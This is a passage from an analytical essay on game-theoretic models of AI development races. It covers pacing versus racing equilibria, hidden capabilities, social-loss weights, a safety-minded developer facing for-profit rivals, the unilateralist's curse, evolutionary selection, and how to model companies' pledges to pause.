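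Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to support. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the two cut-offs fall to 1% and 2.5%, so at a hazard of 3% the racing profile would no longer be an equilibrium. This effect depends on how the hazard behaves near the threshold. If the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close safety progress comes to full speed, because racing firms would pull away from the threshold so slowly that they would face little danger for a long time.

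Patience also helps when the hazard rises as firms advance, because patient firms give more weight to the dangers they would reach later in the race.

### Hidden capabilities

The analysis so far has assumed that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, a firm may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. During the lag, the rival can't see the model, and the model creates neither profit nor danger.

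A firm that secretly races for the length of the lag gains a lead that its rival can't remove by racing in response. In the example, a one-year lag gives it a lead equal to half a year of racing. Its profit is then about 3% higher than if its rival had kept level, and it keeps this advantage until disaster strikes. A longer lag makes secret racing more tempting. The table gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive, calculated from the paper's formulas.

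| Yearly hazard | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | Equilibrium profiles without a lag | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 33.3 | Racing | None |
| 2.1% | 32.3 | 33.3 | Both | 1.1 years |
| 2.5% | 28.6 | 33.3 | Both | 5.6 years |
| 3% | 25 | 33.3 | Both | 11.8 years |
| 6% | 14.3 | 33.3 | Pacing | No limit |

At 6%, a firm would keep pacing beside a pacing rival even if the rival never responded to a breakaway, because the extra risk outweighs the 5 points of extra growth. Between 2% and 5%, a firm would race if it could do so unseen forever. It stays at the threshold only because it expects its rival to find out and start racing too.

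A lag also weakens the favorable result for the high-risk region. When capabilities are hidden, Fudenberg and Koh use a less demanding test, which requires only that neither firm can gain by changing its plan at the start. Joint racing passes this test at every level of risk, because a firm that expects an equal rival to race can't reduce the hazard by slowing down alone.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment. Firms could, for instance, let an outside organisation such as METR, which evaluates AI models, track their internal research. In the numerical example, such a commitment matters most when the hazard is just above 2%, where even a lag of 14 months would prevent pacing.

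Faster detection doesn't always help, however. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, firms that stop can't start again, and each would like its rival to stop first. Faster detection reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. If firms trust each other moderately, this can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, although even faster detection restores it.

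### Why danger restrains these firms

Joint pacing carries no risk in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, so a higher hazard makes breaking the arrangement less attractive without changing the value of keeping it. In Tan's model, by contrast, the countries face the same expected loss whichever of them deploys first.

This works only if a firm's restraint affects what its rival does next. As in Tan's result, when a firm is level with a rival that will race regardless, the rival's capability determines the hazard, so slowing down does not make the firm safer. Fudenberg and Koh's firms avoid this problem because they can pause without leaving the race for good, and they can observe and respond to each other.

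The firms also don't need a binding promise to pace. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, each firm decides only once how to divide its resources, so it can influence its rivals only by committing to caution in advance. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms at the threshold can each pace as long as both have paced so far, and race forever if either one races. Between the two cut-offs, this threat is credible because racing is a firm's best response to a rival that races.

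A rival must also have time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a pause agreed between two countries, one of which is six months behind the other. If the leader stopped, the follower would initially need 12 months to catch up, because it draws most of its progress from the leader's discoveries and has fewer left to learn from as the gap closes. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a follower that secretly resumed development would catch up. After two years, it would need less than six months.

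The less time the leader has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. In Gan's illustrative example, monitoring is worth its cost until month 18.9 of the pause. Halving the cost extends this limit to month 31.8, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. At the original cost, the limit moves to month 25.5 if both countries also carry out verified safety research. All of these periods are shorter than the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan uses as a test case. The dates depend on assumed national payoffs and shouldn't be read as forecasts. But the example shows that monitoring a rival may not be enough to sustain a pause if the rival's ability to catch up keeps growing.

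### Adding a social loss

In a footnote, Fudenberg and Koh say that if firms counted any of society's losses, pacing would be easier to support and there would be fewer conditions under which both firms always race. They don't model this case, but the example gives an idea of how large the effect would be.

Let *L* be the extra loss that a firm attaches to a disaster, in years of its current profit. It is the harm to others multiplied by the firm's concern weight, and it excludes the lost profits, which the model already counts. With a hazard of 1% and a discount rate of 5%, racing forever brings an expected loss of

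*L* × 0.01/(0.05 + 0.01) = *L*/6

Joint racing is then worth 50 − *L*/6, while pacing is still worth 33.3, so the two are equal when *L* is 100. If a disaster would harm others by the equivalent of a million years of the firm's profit, a concern weight of 0.0001 would be enough to reverse the firms' joint preference.

The required loss rises quickly as the hazard falls:

| Yearly hazard | Value of joint racing for profit alone | Social loss *L* at which firms prefer joint pacing |
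|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 40 | 29 |
| 1% | 50 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 66.7 | 367 |
| 0.1% | 90.9 | 2,936 |

As before, firms that prefer joint pacing won't necessarily pace. Suppose a firm at the threshold is ahead of a rival that always races. At a hazard of 1%, the firm would gain from slowing down briefly only if its *L* were above 240. A firm with an *L* of 150 would prefer both firms to pace, but it would race against this rival. A firm can therefore need much less moral concern to have a reason to cooperate than to have a reason to slow down alone.

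The result also depends on whether the harm grows with the economy. Pacing raises the firms' profits by 2% a year, so a fixed loss of 200 years of profit equals only 100 years of profit at the level they earn 35 years later. If the loss grew at the same rate as the profits of racing firms, racing would cost *L*/2 rather than *L*/6, and the preference would reverse at an *L* of 33. A modeller who leaves this assumption unstated could overestimate or underestimate how much concern is needed by a factor of three.

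### The selfish baseline and its limits

A model with purely selfish firms can serve as a baseline, even for someone who doubts that real developers are selfish, because it shows how much restraint firms would show without a moral motive. In the example, two firms that pace at a hazard of 3% may only be protecting their profits, so their restraint isn't evidence that they care about other people. Racing at 3% doesn't prove indifference either, since a firm that slows down alone beside an equal rival doesn't lower the danger.

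The baseline also shows how much selfish firms could gain from cooperating. In Gan's model of selfish competition, three labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months. Each lab gains from arriving sooner but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, so the labs go faster than is good for them as a group. Much of the restraint that looks like a moral sacrifice for one lab could therefore be in the interest of all of them.

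Below the lower cut-off, profit supports no lasting restraint, and the baseline leaves out the most. At a hazard of 1%, racing is more profitable for both firms but far worse for anyone who would bear the disaster without sharing in those profits. Because both firms prefer to race, they have no coordination problem left to solve, and better monitoring would not slow them down. They would slow down only if they cared about the harm to others or a government made them pay for it.

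"Low" risk in this model means low compared with the growth in profits, and it can be high by ordinary standards. If racing together raised profits by 40% a year and *g* was still 0.5, the lower cut-off would be 20%. (The discount rate would have to be above 40%.) Selfish firms would then race even at a hazard of 19% a year, which means about a one-in-six chance of disaster in the first year.

In the baseline, at a hazard of 1%, pacing costs each firm 16.7 years of current profit, a third of what racing is worth. A company that paced anyway might be acting on motives outside the model's profits, such as moral concern or fear of lawsuits or regulation. It might also think the hazard is 3%, in which case pacing could serve its profits.

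## A safety-minded developer among indifferent rivals

A company that gives up profit for safety may still fail to make AI safer if its rivals don't share its concern. OpenAI's founders set it up to put the public interest ahead of profit. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days and the company got a new board. The episode led the economist Joshua Gans (a different researcher from Gan) to examine whether such an organisation could have worked. In *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* (2025), he concluded that it could not, even if safe AGI is possible and funders are willing to give up profit for it.

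### Why the for-profit firm has more to gain

In Gans's model, developers can sell safe AGI or "unrestricted" AGI, which causes the harm but is preferred by some users. The safety-minded developer wants as little unrestricted AGI in use as possible, as long as its own revenue covers its costs, while its rival wants only profit. Either can develop AGI, at considerable cost.

Gans explains the reasoning in words in a blog post, *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?* As an illustration, suppose each of 100 users would pay 10 for the safe product. On top of that, they would pay a premium for the unrestricted one, and these premiums are spread evenly from 0 to 10 across users. Extra copies cost nothing.

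A for-profit firm with no competitor earns the most by selling both products, the safe one at 10 and the unrestricted one at 15. The 50 users with premiums above 5 buy the unrestricted product and the other 50 buy the safe one, so the firm earns 1,250. If it sold only the unrestricted product, it could earn at most 1,000. The firm therefore has a selfish reason to offer a safe product, because selling both lets it charge more to the users who care most about having no restrictions.

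A safety-minded developer with no competitor would sell only the safe product and earn 1,000. If whoever comes second stays out of the market, the for-profit firm can spend up to 1,250 on winning without making a loss, while the safety-minded developer can spend only 1,000. Gans therefore expects the for-profit firm to win.

Arriving first would help the safety-minded developer if development were expensive enough. Suppose it costs 400. Once the safety-minded developer has paid for its own system, it could respond to a rival by giving the safe product away. The rival could then earn only 250 from the unrestricted product, so it wouldn't enter, and nobody would sell unrestricted AGI.

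### How competition spreads the harmful product

If development costs only 100, the rival enters even if the safe product is free. According to Gans, a for-profit firm that faces a safe competitor sells only the unrestricted product. One reason is that a second safe product would start a price war, which would also lower the price of the unrestricted one. The table shows the results for different prices of the safe product. A negative price means the developer pays people to use it.

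| Price of the safe product | Rival's best price | Users of the unrestricted product | Safety-minded developer's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 75 | 125 |
| 2 | 6 | 60 | 80 |
| 0 | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| −5 | 2.5 | 25 | −375 |
| −10 | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |

The safety-minded developer has to charge about 2.8 to recover its costs of 100. At that price, 64 people use the unrestricted product, compared with 50 if the for-profit firm were the only seller. A firm with no competitor can charge a lot for the unrestricted product, because users who won't pay that much will buy its safe product instead. When a competitor sells the safe product, the firm would lose those users entirely, so it cuts its price to keep them.

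A safety-minded developer that foresees this competition has no reason to try to win the race, and the for-profit firm wins either way. Gans thinks such a developer might at best delay unrestricted AGI or make it a little easier for other companies to sell safe products. He concludes that lasting safety would require a global, government-run project.

Gans's explanation changed between versions of the paper. In the abstract of the 2023 working paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, he wrote that the developer, facing competition, has "neither the incentive nor ability" to minimise unrestricted AGI and "cannot preempt" it. In the 2025 abstract, he wrote that the developer could do so only "at a prohibitive financial cost" and therefore "does not preempt".

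In the example, a developer that has to break even can't reduce the number of people using the unrestricted product below 50. One with enough money could reduce it to 25 by paying people 5 each to use the safe product, for a total cost of 475 including development. That is 19 for every user it diverts, almost twice what anyone would pay for the safe product.

Wealthy funders could also deter a rival by threatening to spend. A rival with development costs of 100 would stay out if it expected the safety-minded developer to pay users about 3.7 each. The developer would never have to make these payments if the rival believed the threat. But the rival would have to be convinced that the funders cared enough to carry out the threat even after it had entered, so a reputation for strong concern could be worth more than the money.

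### Which assumptions carry the result

The safety-minded developer fails because it has to cover its costs and because of how its rival responds. Weak concern can't explain the failure, since minimising harm is already its only aim. Raising its concern weight in the model would change nothing unless the developer's funders were also willing to lose money.

The claim that competition spreads unrestricted AGI depends on the for-profit firm selling a safe product when it has no competitor. If maintaining two versions were too expensive, the firm would sell only the unrestricted one at a price of 10, and all 100 users would buy it. A safety-minded competitor charging 2.8 would reduce the number of unrestricted users to 64, so in this case entering the market would do good.

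Gans's developer also gives no weight to the benefits of AI. In the original example, its entry adds 14 users of the unrestricted product but lowers prices from 10 and 15 to about 2.8 and 6.4. A developer that cared about users' gains as well as the harm might consider entry worthwhile, in which case the model's objective would rank the outcomes in the wrong order for that developer.

The harm in the model depends on how many people use the unrestricted product. This assumption fits misuse, such as fraud or cyberattacks, better than it fits loss of control. A single uncontrolled system might be enough to cause a catastrophe, in which case the number of users matters less than who builds the system and how carefully.

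Unlike the firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Gans's for-profit rival doesn't fear a catastrophe, so it has no reason to slow down when another developer commits to caution. Both models still lead to proposals for public projects. UChicago Harris reports that Switzerland is pursuing one similar to the safety-first project in the model of Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn.

### Competing because one believes oneself safer

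A safer developer can lower the total risk by joining a race, as in the earlier example. If the rival's system would carry a 20% chance of disaster and the entrant's 10%, and each is equally likely to win, entry lowers the risk from 20% to 15%.

But entry may also make both developers hurry. If racing adds 6 percentage points to the risk of each system, the total risk becomes half of 16% plus half of 26%, or 21%, which is higher than it would be without the entrant. In this example, entry reduces the risk only if racing adds less than 5 points.

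If the entrant's only aim is to avoid a disaster, its choice depends on what it believes about the risks, not on how much it cares. Suppose it counts a disaster as a loss of *D*. Staying out then brings an expected loss of 0.20*D*, and entering brings 0.15*D* or 0.21*D*. Making *D* a hundred times larger doesn't change which option has the smaller expected loss.

The size of the concern matters again if entering is profitable. Suppose entry brings a profit of 1 and racing adds 6 points. The developer then stays out only if the extra expected harm, 0.01*D*, is more than 1, which requires *D* to be above 100. If racing adds nothing, profit and safety both favour entry, so selfish and altruistic developers both enter. A company's decision to compete is therefore poor evidence of its concern unless we know what effects it expected.

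Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given this kind of reason for its own work. *Claude's Constitution* calls the company's strategy a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. The bet rests on the beliefs that Anthropic is safer than the developers that would otherwise lead and that staying out wouldn't prevent powerful AI.

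In this example, the case for entry depends on how likely AI is to come anyway. If the rival is certain to build its system, staying out leaves a 20% risk. If the chance is only 70%, staying out leaves a 14% risk, and entering raises it to 15% even if racing adds no risk. Entry therefore lowers the risk only if the rival has more than a 75% chance of succeeding without competition.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a further reason for working at the frontier. Anthropic expected that many serious safety problems would appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods would work only on large models. It acknowledged that research done for safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. To limit that effect, it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it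 for safety research and released it only after the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

These steps may reduce the risk that racing adds, but they don't show how large that risk is. In *Against racing to AGI*, which is about countries, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that we should expect it to be substantial, because racing makes opponents more likely to race and because rapid development leaves less time for caution and for society to adapt. A company can't use either argument to work out whether its own entry adds 1 point of risk or 10.

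Being the more careful developer also matters less if the technical problem is extremely hard. If the rival's system has a 90% chance of causing a disaster and the entrant's has an 88% chance, entry raises the risk when racing adds more than 1 percentage point. In 2023, Anthropic considered such a scenario, in which AI safety is essentially unsolvable. It said that its role would be to provide evidence of the danger and warn others, and added that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot.

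### Racing to the top

An entrant could also make its rivals safer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes an attempt to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies start to compete on safety. In the example where racing adds 6 points to each system, suppose the entrant's influence also takes 4 points off the rival's risk. The total risk is then half of 16% plus half of 22%, or 19%, which is slightly better than staying out.

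The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which draws others into that race. He thinks this is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are still inadequate. He also points out that a company can race to the top from second place.

Suppose an entrant that stays slightly behind wins only 20% of the time but adds only 1 point to each system's risk. If its influence lowers the rival's risk by 4 points, the total risk is about 16%, compared with 19% for an entrant at the frontier. But the follower may have less influence, and if it had none, the total risk would also be 19%. Anthropic also argues that it needs frontier models for its research.

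Beliefs can change while values stay the same. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that he had become convinced over the previous few months that companies must slow the improvement of AI capabilities. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. If we take this explanation at face value, a modeller should represent his change of mind as a new estimate of the danger and leave his concern weight unchanged.

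Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because safeguards, testing and careful training can change the odds. This is a fair criticism of any model with fixed risks, including the example here. However, a company that thinks its own choices make a large difference will find it easier to believe that it should be in the race. Several companies could each estimate their own risk at 10% and everyone else's at 20%, although most of them would have to be wrong.

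### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can make the world more dangerous even if they are all altruistic and unbiased. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when several people share an aim, each can take an action that affects everyone, and each judges independently whether the action would do good. The action happens if even one of them decides to take it. The person who acts is therefore the one with the most optimistic estimate, which is likely to be too optimistic.

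Suppose starting a powerful AI project would be harmful, and each developer independently has an 80% chance of judging this correctly. A single developer would wrongly go ahead 20% of the time. With five developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Adding more well-meaning developers therefore increases the danger, even though each is as careful as before.

The problem resembles the winner's curse in auctions. If several companies bid for an oil field of uncertain value, the highest bidder is often the one that overestimated that value the most, so a sensible bidder bids less than its own estimate suggests.

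A developer can make a similar correction by considering why nobody else has acted. Suppose everyone at first thinks the project is equally likely to be helpful or harmful. A developer whose own study is favourable should put the chance that the project is helpful at 80%. If it then learns that two others studied the question and reached the opposite conclusion, the chance falls to 20%. If four others did so, it falls to about 1.5%. The correction is smaller if the others stayed out because they lacked money or talent, or if all the developers relied on the same evidence.

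Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest several remedies, including sharing information and deferring to the judgement of the group. If the five developers had agreed to follow a majority vote, they would have started the harmful project about 6% of the time and a helpful one 94% of the time. Such an agreement doesn't require developers to change their values, but they must give up acting on their own judgement, including when they think the others are mistaken.

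*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* applies the curse to AI and suggests that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. That actor might be less concerned about a catastrophe, or it might care as much as the others but estimate the risk to be lower. Better shared evidence could stop a concerned developer that has misjudged the risk, but not an indifferent one.

Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite bias, towards inaction. If a safety agreement takes effect only once all developers have signed, the developer most pessimistic about it decides whether it does. Even if all the developers are altruistic, one of them could then block an agreement that most of them rightly thought would help.

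### How selection can remove a costly value

In the models so far, developers choose their actions by considering the consequences. Evolutionary game theory instead models a race by giving each player a fixed strategy. Strategies that bring more material success spread because other players copy them or because unsuccessful players disappear.

The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts applied this approach to AI in *To Regulate or Not* (2020). Pairs of teams, drawn from a larger population, compete over many rounds. In each round, a team can take precautions, which cost money, or skip them and advance faster. Teams earn a small benefit each round from their products so far, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A team that skips precautions risks a setback that wipes out its earnings.

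The length of the race determines which rewards matter most. In a short race, the prize dominates. Suppose careless teams are 1.5 times as fast and have a 50% risk of a setback. If two careful teams earn 1 each per round on average, the payoffs are:

| Own strategy | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 0 |
| Careless | 1.5 | 0.75 |

A careless team that faces a careful one wins the whole prize instead of half. It earns the prize 1.5 times as fast but keeps it only half the time, so it earns 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.5 times what a careful team would earn against the same rival. A team earns more by being careless against either kind of rival, so carelessness spreads, although every team would earn more if all were careful.

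If *s* is the speed of a careless team relative to a careful one, all teams would be better off being careful when the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/*s*. But selection favours careful teams over careless ones only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). At *s* = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is between them, selection favours careless teams even though every team would benefit if all were careful.

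In a long race, the prize is spread over so many rounds that the regular benefits and the cost of precautions matter more. Suppose the two teams divide a benefit of 4 each round, and precautions cost 1. At the same speed advantage, all teams earn more by being careful if the risk of a setback is above 50%, and selection favours careful teams over careless ones above 64%. Selection therefore works against the teams' common interest only between 50% and 64%, a much narrower range than in the short race.

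Detection can reverse the problem in a long race. In Han and colleagues' model, a careless team that is caught loses its benefit for the round, and a careful rival gets the whole benefit. With a 50% chance of detection, careful teams do better than careless ones in this example even when there is no risk of a setback. At a 10% risk of a setback, two careless teams would earn 1.35 each and two careful ones only 1, so selection can produce more caution than is profitable for the teams as a group. Han and colleagues find that encouraging risk-taking would raise welfare under such conditions. But they measure welfare by the teams' own earnings, so the finding doesn't apply where most of the harm would fall on the public.

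The model also includes teams that start carefully and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. In a long race, such a team loses little to a careless rival, because the rival gains an advantage only in the first round, but in a short race that early lead is enough to win the prize.

These payoffs do not include moral concern, though it may be why a team is careful. Suppose 90% of teams in the short race are careful because they fear harming the public. They earn 0.9 on average, and the careless ones earn about 1.43. In the model, a team compares its earnings with another team's and copies that team with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is how much more the other team earns and β is how strongly success influences copying. If β is 1, a careful team copies a careless one 63% of the time, and the reverse happens 37% of the time. Carelessness therefore tends to spread, at a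 rate that does not depend on how much the careful teams care about the public.

A value that puts a developer at a disadvantage can survive if it also brings material advantages. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He reports that other companies then become much more interested in those practices, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. In the short race, selection would favour caution only if such advantages were worth more than 0.625 per round to a careful team. If safety practices spread this way, companies with no moral concern would adopt them too.

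### When selection describes a race better than choice

Selection is a good description when there are many competitors, success is easy to see, and unsuccessful strategies soon lose money or staff. It can work within companies as well as between them. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic will probably undergo "amoral drift" towards maximising profit. Both have tried to limit shareholders' ability to push them in that direction, but other stakeholders still have unconstrained power. A critic summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that Anthropic's governance and investment structures would withstand real pressure.

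A company could become less cautious without any of its leaders changing their values. Investors might give more money to faster companies, or employees who favoured caution might leave. A model that gave the company a fixed weight on safety concern would miss this change, so it could describe the founders accurately and still predict the company's later behaviour badly.

Selection responds poorly to rare catastrophes because teams decide whom to copy based on the results they have seen. If each of 20 careless teams has an independent 1% chance of disaster, there is an 82% chance that all of them escape. Observers would then see 20 successes and no reason for caution. The first disaster could also end the race for everyone, leaving no team to learn from it. The evolutionary model averages over successes and setbacks, so it overstates how much real competition would discourage this kind of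 risk.

Deliberate choice better describes a single decision by a company's leaders, such as whether to release a dangerous system or keep a promise to pause. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, and their leaders can think through risks that have never occurred. As long as they control the company and have money to spend, they can also act on values that reduce profit. Gans's result depends on that money running out, while the evolutionary result depends on others copying whoever earns more. A safety-minded company with patient funders could withstand both pressures for years, and a short race might end before selection had much effect on who was in charge.

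## A pledge to stop: concerns that work as rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised in writing to stop under certain conditions. Such promises are hard to model in game theory because a payoff function trades off a catastrophe against everything else the developer wants, whereas a promise to stop seems to rule out an action no matter what the developer could gain by it. How a modeller represents the promise determines when the model predicts that the developer will break it.

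### Two written pledges

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the late stages of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

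It is unclear whether this promise still stands. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI without mentioning the promise. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he doesn't say what would trigger them or offer to stop competing. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. However, Altman did not revoke the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

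Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated the company's September 2023 commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in February and dropped this commitment. Anthropic explained that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The company said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

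Its new promises to delay depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
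| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these promises requires a delay in a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause in other cases. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company promises only to "strongly consider" doing so.

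According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". In *The end of voluntary pauses*, a commentary in the newsletter Transformer, Hashim thought it more accurate to say Anthropic "will not" keep such a commitment. He added that voluntary pledges were supposed to help governments impose a minimum standard on every company, but had not done so.

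### Cost, constraint or conditional strategy

A modeller could treat breaking a pledge as carrying a large penalty, in lost trust, departing staff or a bad conscience. In the example based on Tan's model, where each system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the developer's payoff with a prize of 10 was 7 higher if it deployed first than if it let its rival do so. A penalty of 10 for deploying without safeguards would be enough to deter it. With a prize of 30, the advantage is 23, so the developer would break its pledge despite the same penalty.

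The pledge could also be a side constraint, a term from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A side constraint forbids an act no matter what it would gain, even if breaking the rule once would stop other people from breaking it more often. The modeller removes the forbidden act from the developer's choices and ranks the remaining acts by their payoffs as usual.

A conditional strategy is a plan for what to do in each situation, including what to do if rivals behave differently. These models make different predictions:

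| Model of the pledge | If the prize grows | If a rival drops its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Large cost | The developer breaks the pledge once the advantage exceeds the cost | It breaks the pledge if racing now brings enough extra advantage |
| Side constraint | It keeps the pledge | It keeps the pledge |
| Strategy of matching rivals' safeguards | It keeps the pledge while rivals keep their safeguards | The pledge no longer binds it |

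Anthropic's old pledge looks like a side constraint. Anthropic says the commitment applied whether or not other developers did the same. In a LessWrong discussion of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, readers disagreed about how unconditional the pledge had been. One argued that Anthropic could have written a condition into the policy if it had intended one.

But Anthropic wrote the rule and could rewrite it. If a developer can repeal its own rule by accepting some loss, the rule restrains it only as much as a penalty of that size would. Part of Anthropic's loss was to its reputation. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments from any lab worthless.

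Anthropic also had to decide for itself when the rule applied. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached a higher capability threshold, since reaching one would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A game-theoretic model that only removes the forbidden action leaves out the decision about whether the rule applies, even if the company makes that decision honestly.

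Anthropic's reasons for the revision suggest that it changed which harm it counts. The old pledge limited the risk from Anthropic's own models, as a developer might if it wanted to avoid causing a catastrophe itself. In version 3.0, the company bases its argument on the total risk, as a developer would if it wanted to prevent a catastrophe whoever caused it. Anthropic may also have come to think that pausing while others continued would achieve less, or have become less willing to make sacrifices for safety. The policy's text doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

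The new terms don't require moral concern. In the public-information race of Armstrong and colleagues, even a selfish leader chooses full safety if its lead is large enough. The promise to match careful competitors resembles the best strategy in a coordination game. It is hard to trigger because it requires strong evidence about all relevant competitors. If each of four competitors independently had a 90% chance of having adequate safeguards, the chance that all four did would be only 66%. Two companies with this policy might both be careful or both be careless, since neither promises to go first.

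OpenAI's clause is a conditional strategy too, and low enmity might be enough to explain it. OpenAI says in the Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. Taken literally, this means a suitable rival's success would be worth as much to OpenAI as its own.

Suppose such a rival would have a 10% risk of causing a disaster if OpenAI stepped aside. If they race, each project's risk is 16%, and OpenAI wins 40% of the time. On the scale of Armstrong and colleagues, where *e* is enmity, stepping aside is worth 0.9(1 − *e*) and competing is worth 0.84(1 − 0.6*e*). If *e* is below about 0.15, stepping aside is better, and the clause describes what OpenAI would want to do anyway. If *e* is higher, OpenAI would have to act against these payoffs to keep its promise.

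Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This promise depends on the company's own beliefs. A developer with enough concern about the outcome would keep the promise without a rule, provided it also thought that stopping would help.

### Absolute priority and the continuity condition

Suppose a developer prefers safe success to stopping and stopping to catastrophe, but refuses any chance of catastrophe, however small. These preferences violate the continuity condition of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which requires some gamble between safe success and catastrophe to be exactly as good as stopping. For this developer, any gamble with a chance of catastrophe is worse than stopping, and safe success without that chance is better.

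No finite payoff can represent this preference. Let safe success be worth 1, stopping 0 and catastrophe −*M*. Going ahead with a probability ε of catastrophe is worth

(1 − ε) − ε*M*

This is above zero whenever ε is below 1/(1 + *M*). If *M* is a million, the developer goes ahead at a risk of one in two million. Raising *M* lowers the risk the developer will accept, but never to zero.

An infinite *M* also gives a one-in-a-billion risk and a 50% risk the same payoff, minus infinity. The developer would presumably prefer the smaller risk, but the model can't represent that. In *Multidimensional Utilities* (1954), Melvin Hausner showed how to do without continuity by replacing the single payoff with an ordered list of numbers. With such a list, the developer compares the chances of catastrophe first and considers profit only if those are equal, as a dictionary orders words by their second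 letter only when the first letters match.

Giving absolute priority to avoiding a catastrophe is consistent, but profit would hardly ever matter, because almost every decision could change the chance of catastrophe slightly. It also doesn't always require a developer to stop. In an earlier example, the total risk was 20% if a developer stayed out of the race and 15% if it joined, so a developer with this priority would have to join.

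A company can avoid this by setting a limit on acceptable risk, as Anthropic's old policy did. But under a strict limit of 1% per model, a developer would accept a risk of 0.99% for a small profit and refuse a risk of 1.01% for an enormous one. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith also pointed out in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) that several acts can each stay within the limit but together exceed it. For example, ten models with independent risks of 0.9% each would have a combined risk of 8.6%.

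Very large finite weights satisfy the continuity condition, but they can make predictions depend more on the modeller's guesses about tiny probabilities than on the developer's concern. If *M* is a billion, the developer goes ahead at a risk of one in ten billion and stops at one in 100 million. No safety test could distinguish these risks. If the modeller then assumes that going ahead would lower the risk from a rival by two in 100 million, the developer goes ahead in the second case too.

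A statement about acceptable risk can show how much weight someone claims to give to avoiding a catastrophe. Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million on the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the oceans. If he would have been indifferent between building and not building the bomb at that limit, he considered the loss from a catastrophe about 333,000 times as large as the gain from building it. His earlier refusal to run the risk at all was closer to an absolute rule.

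### Sympathy and commitment

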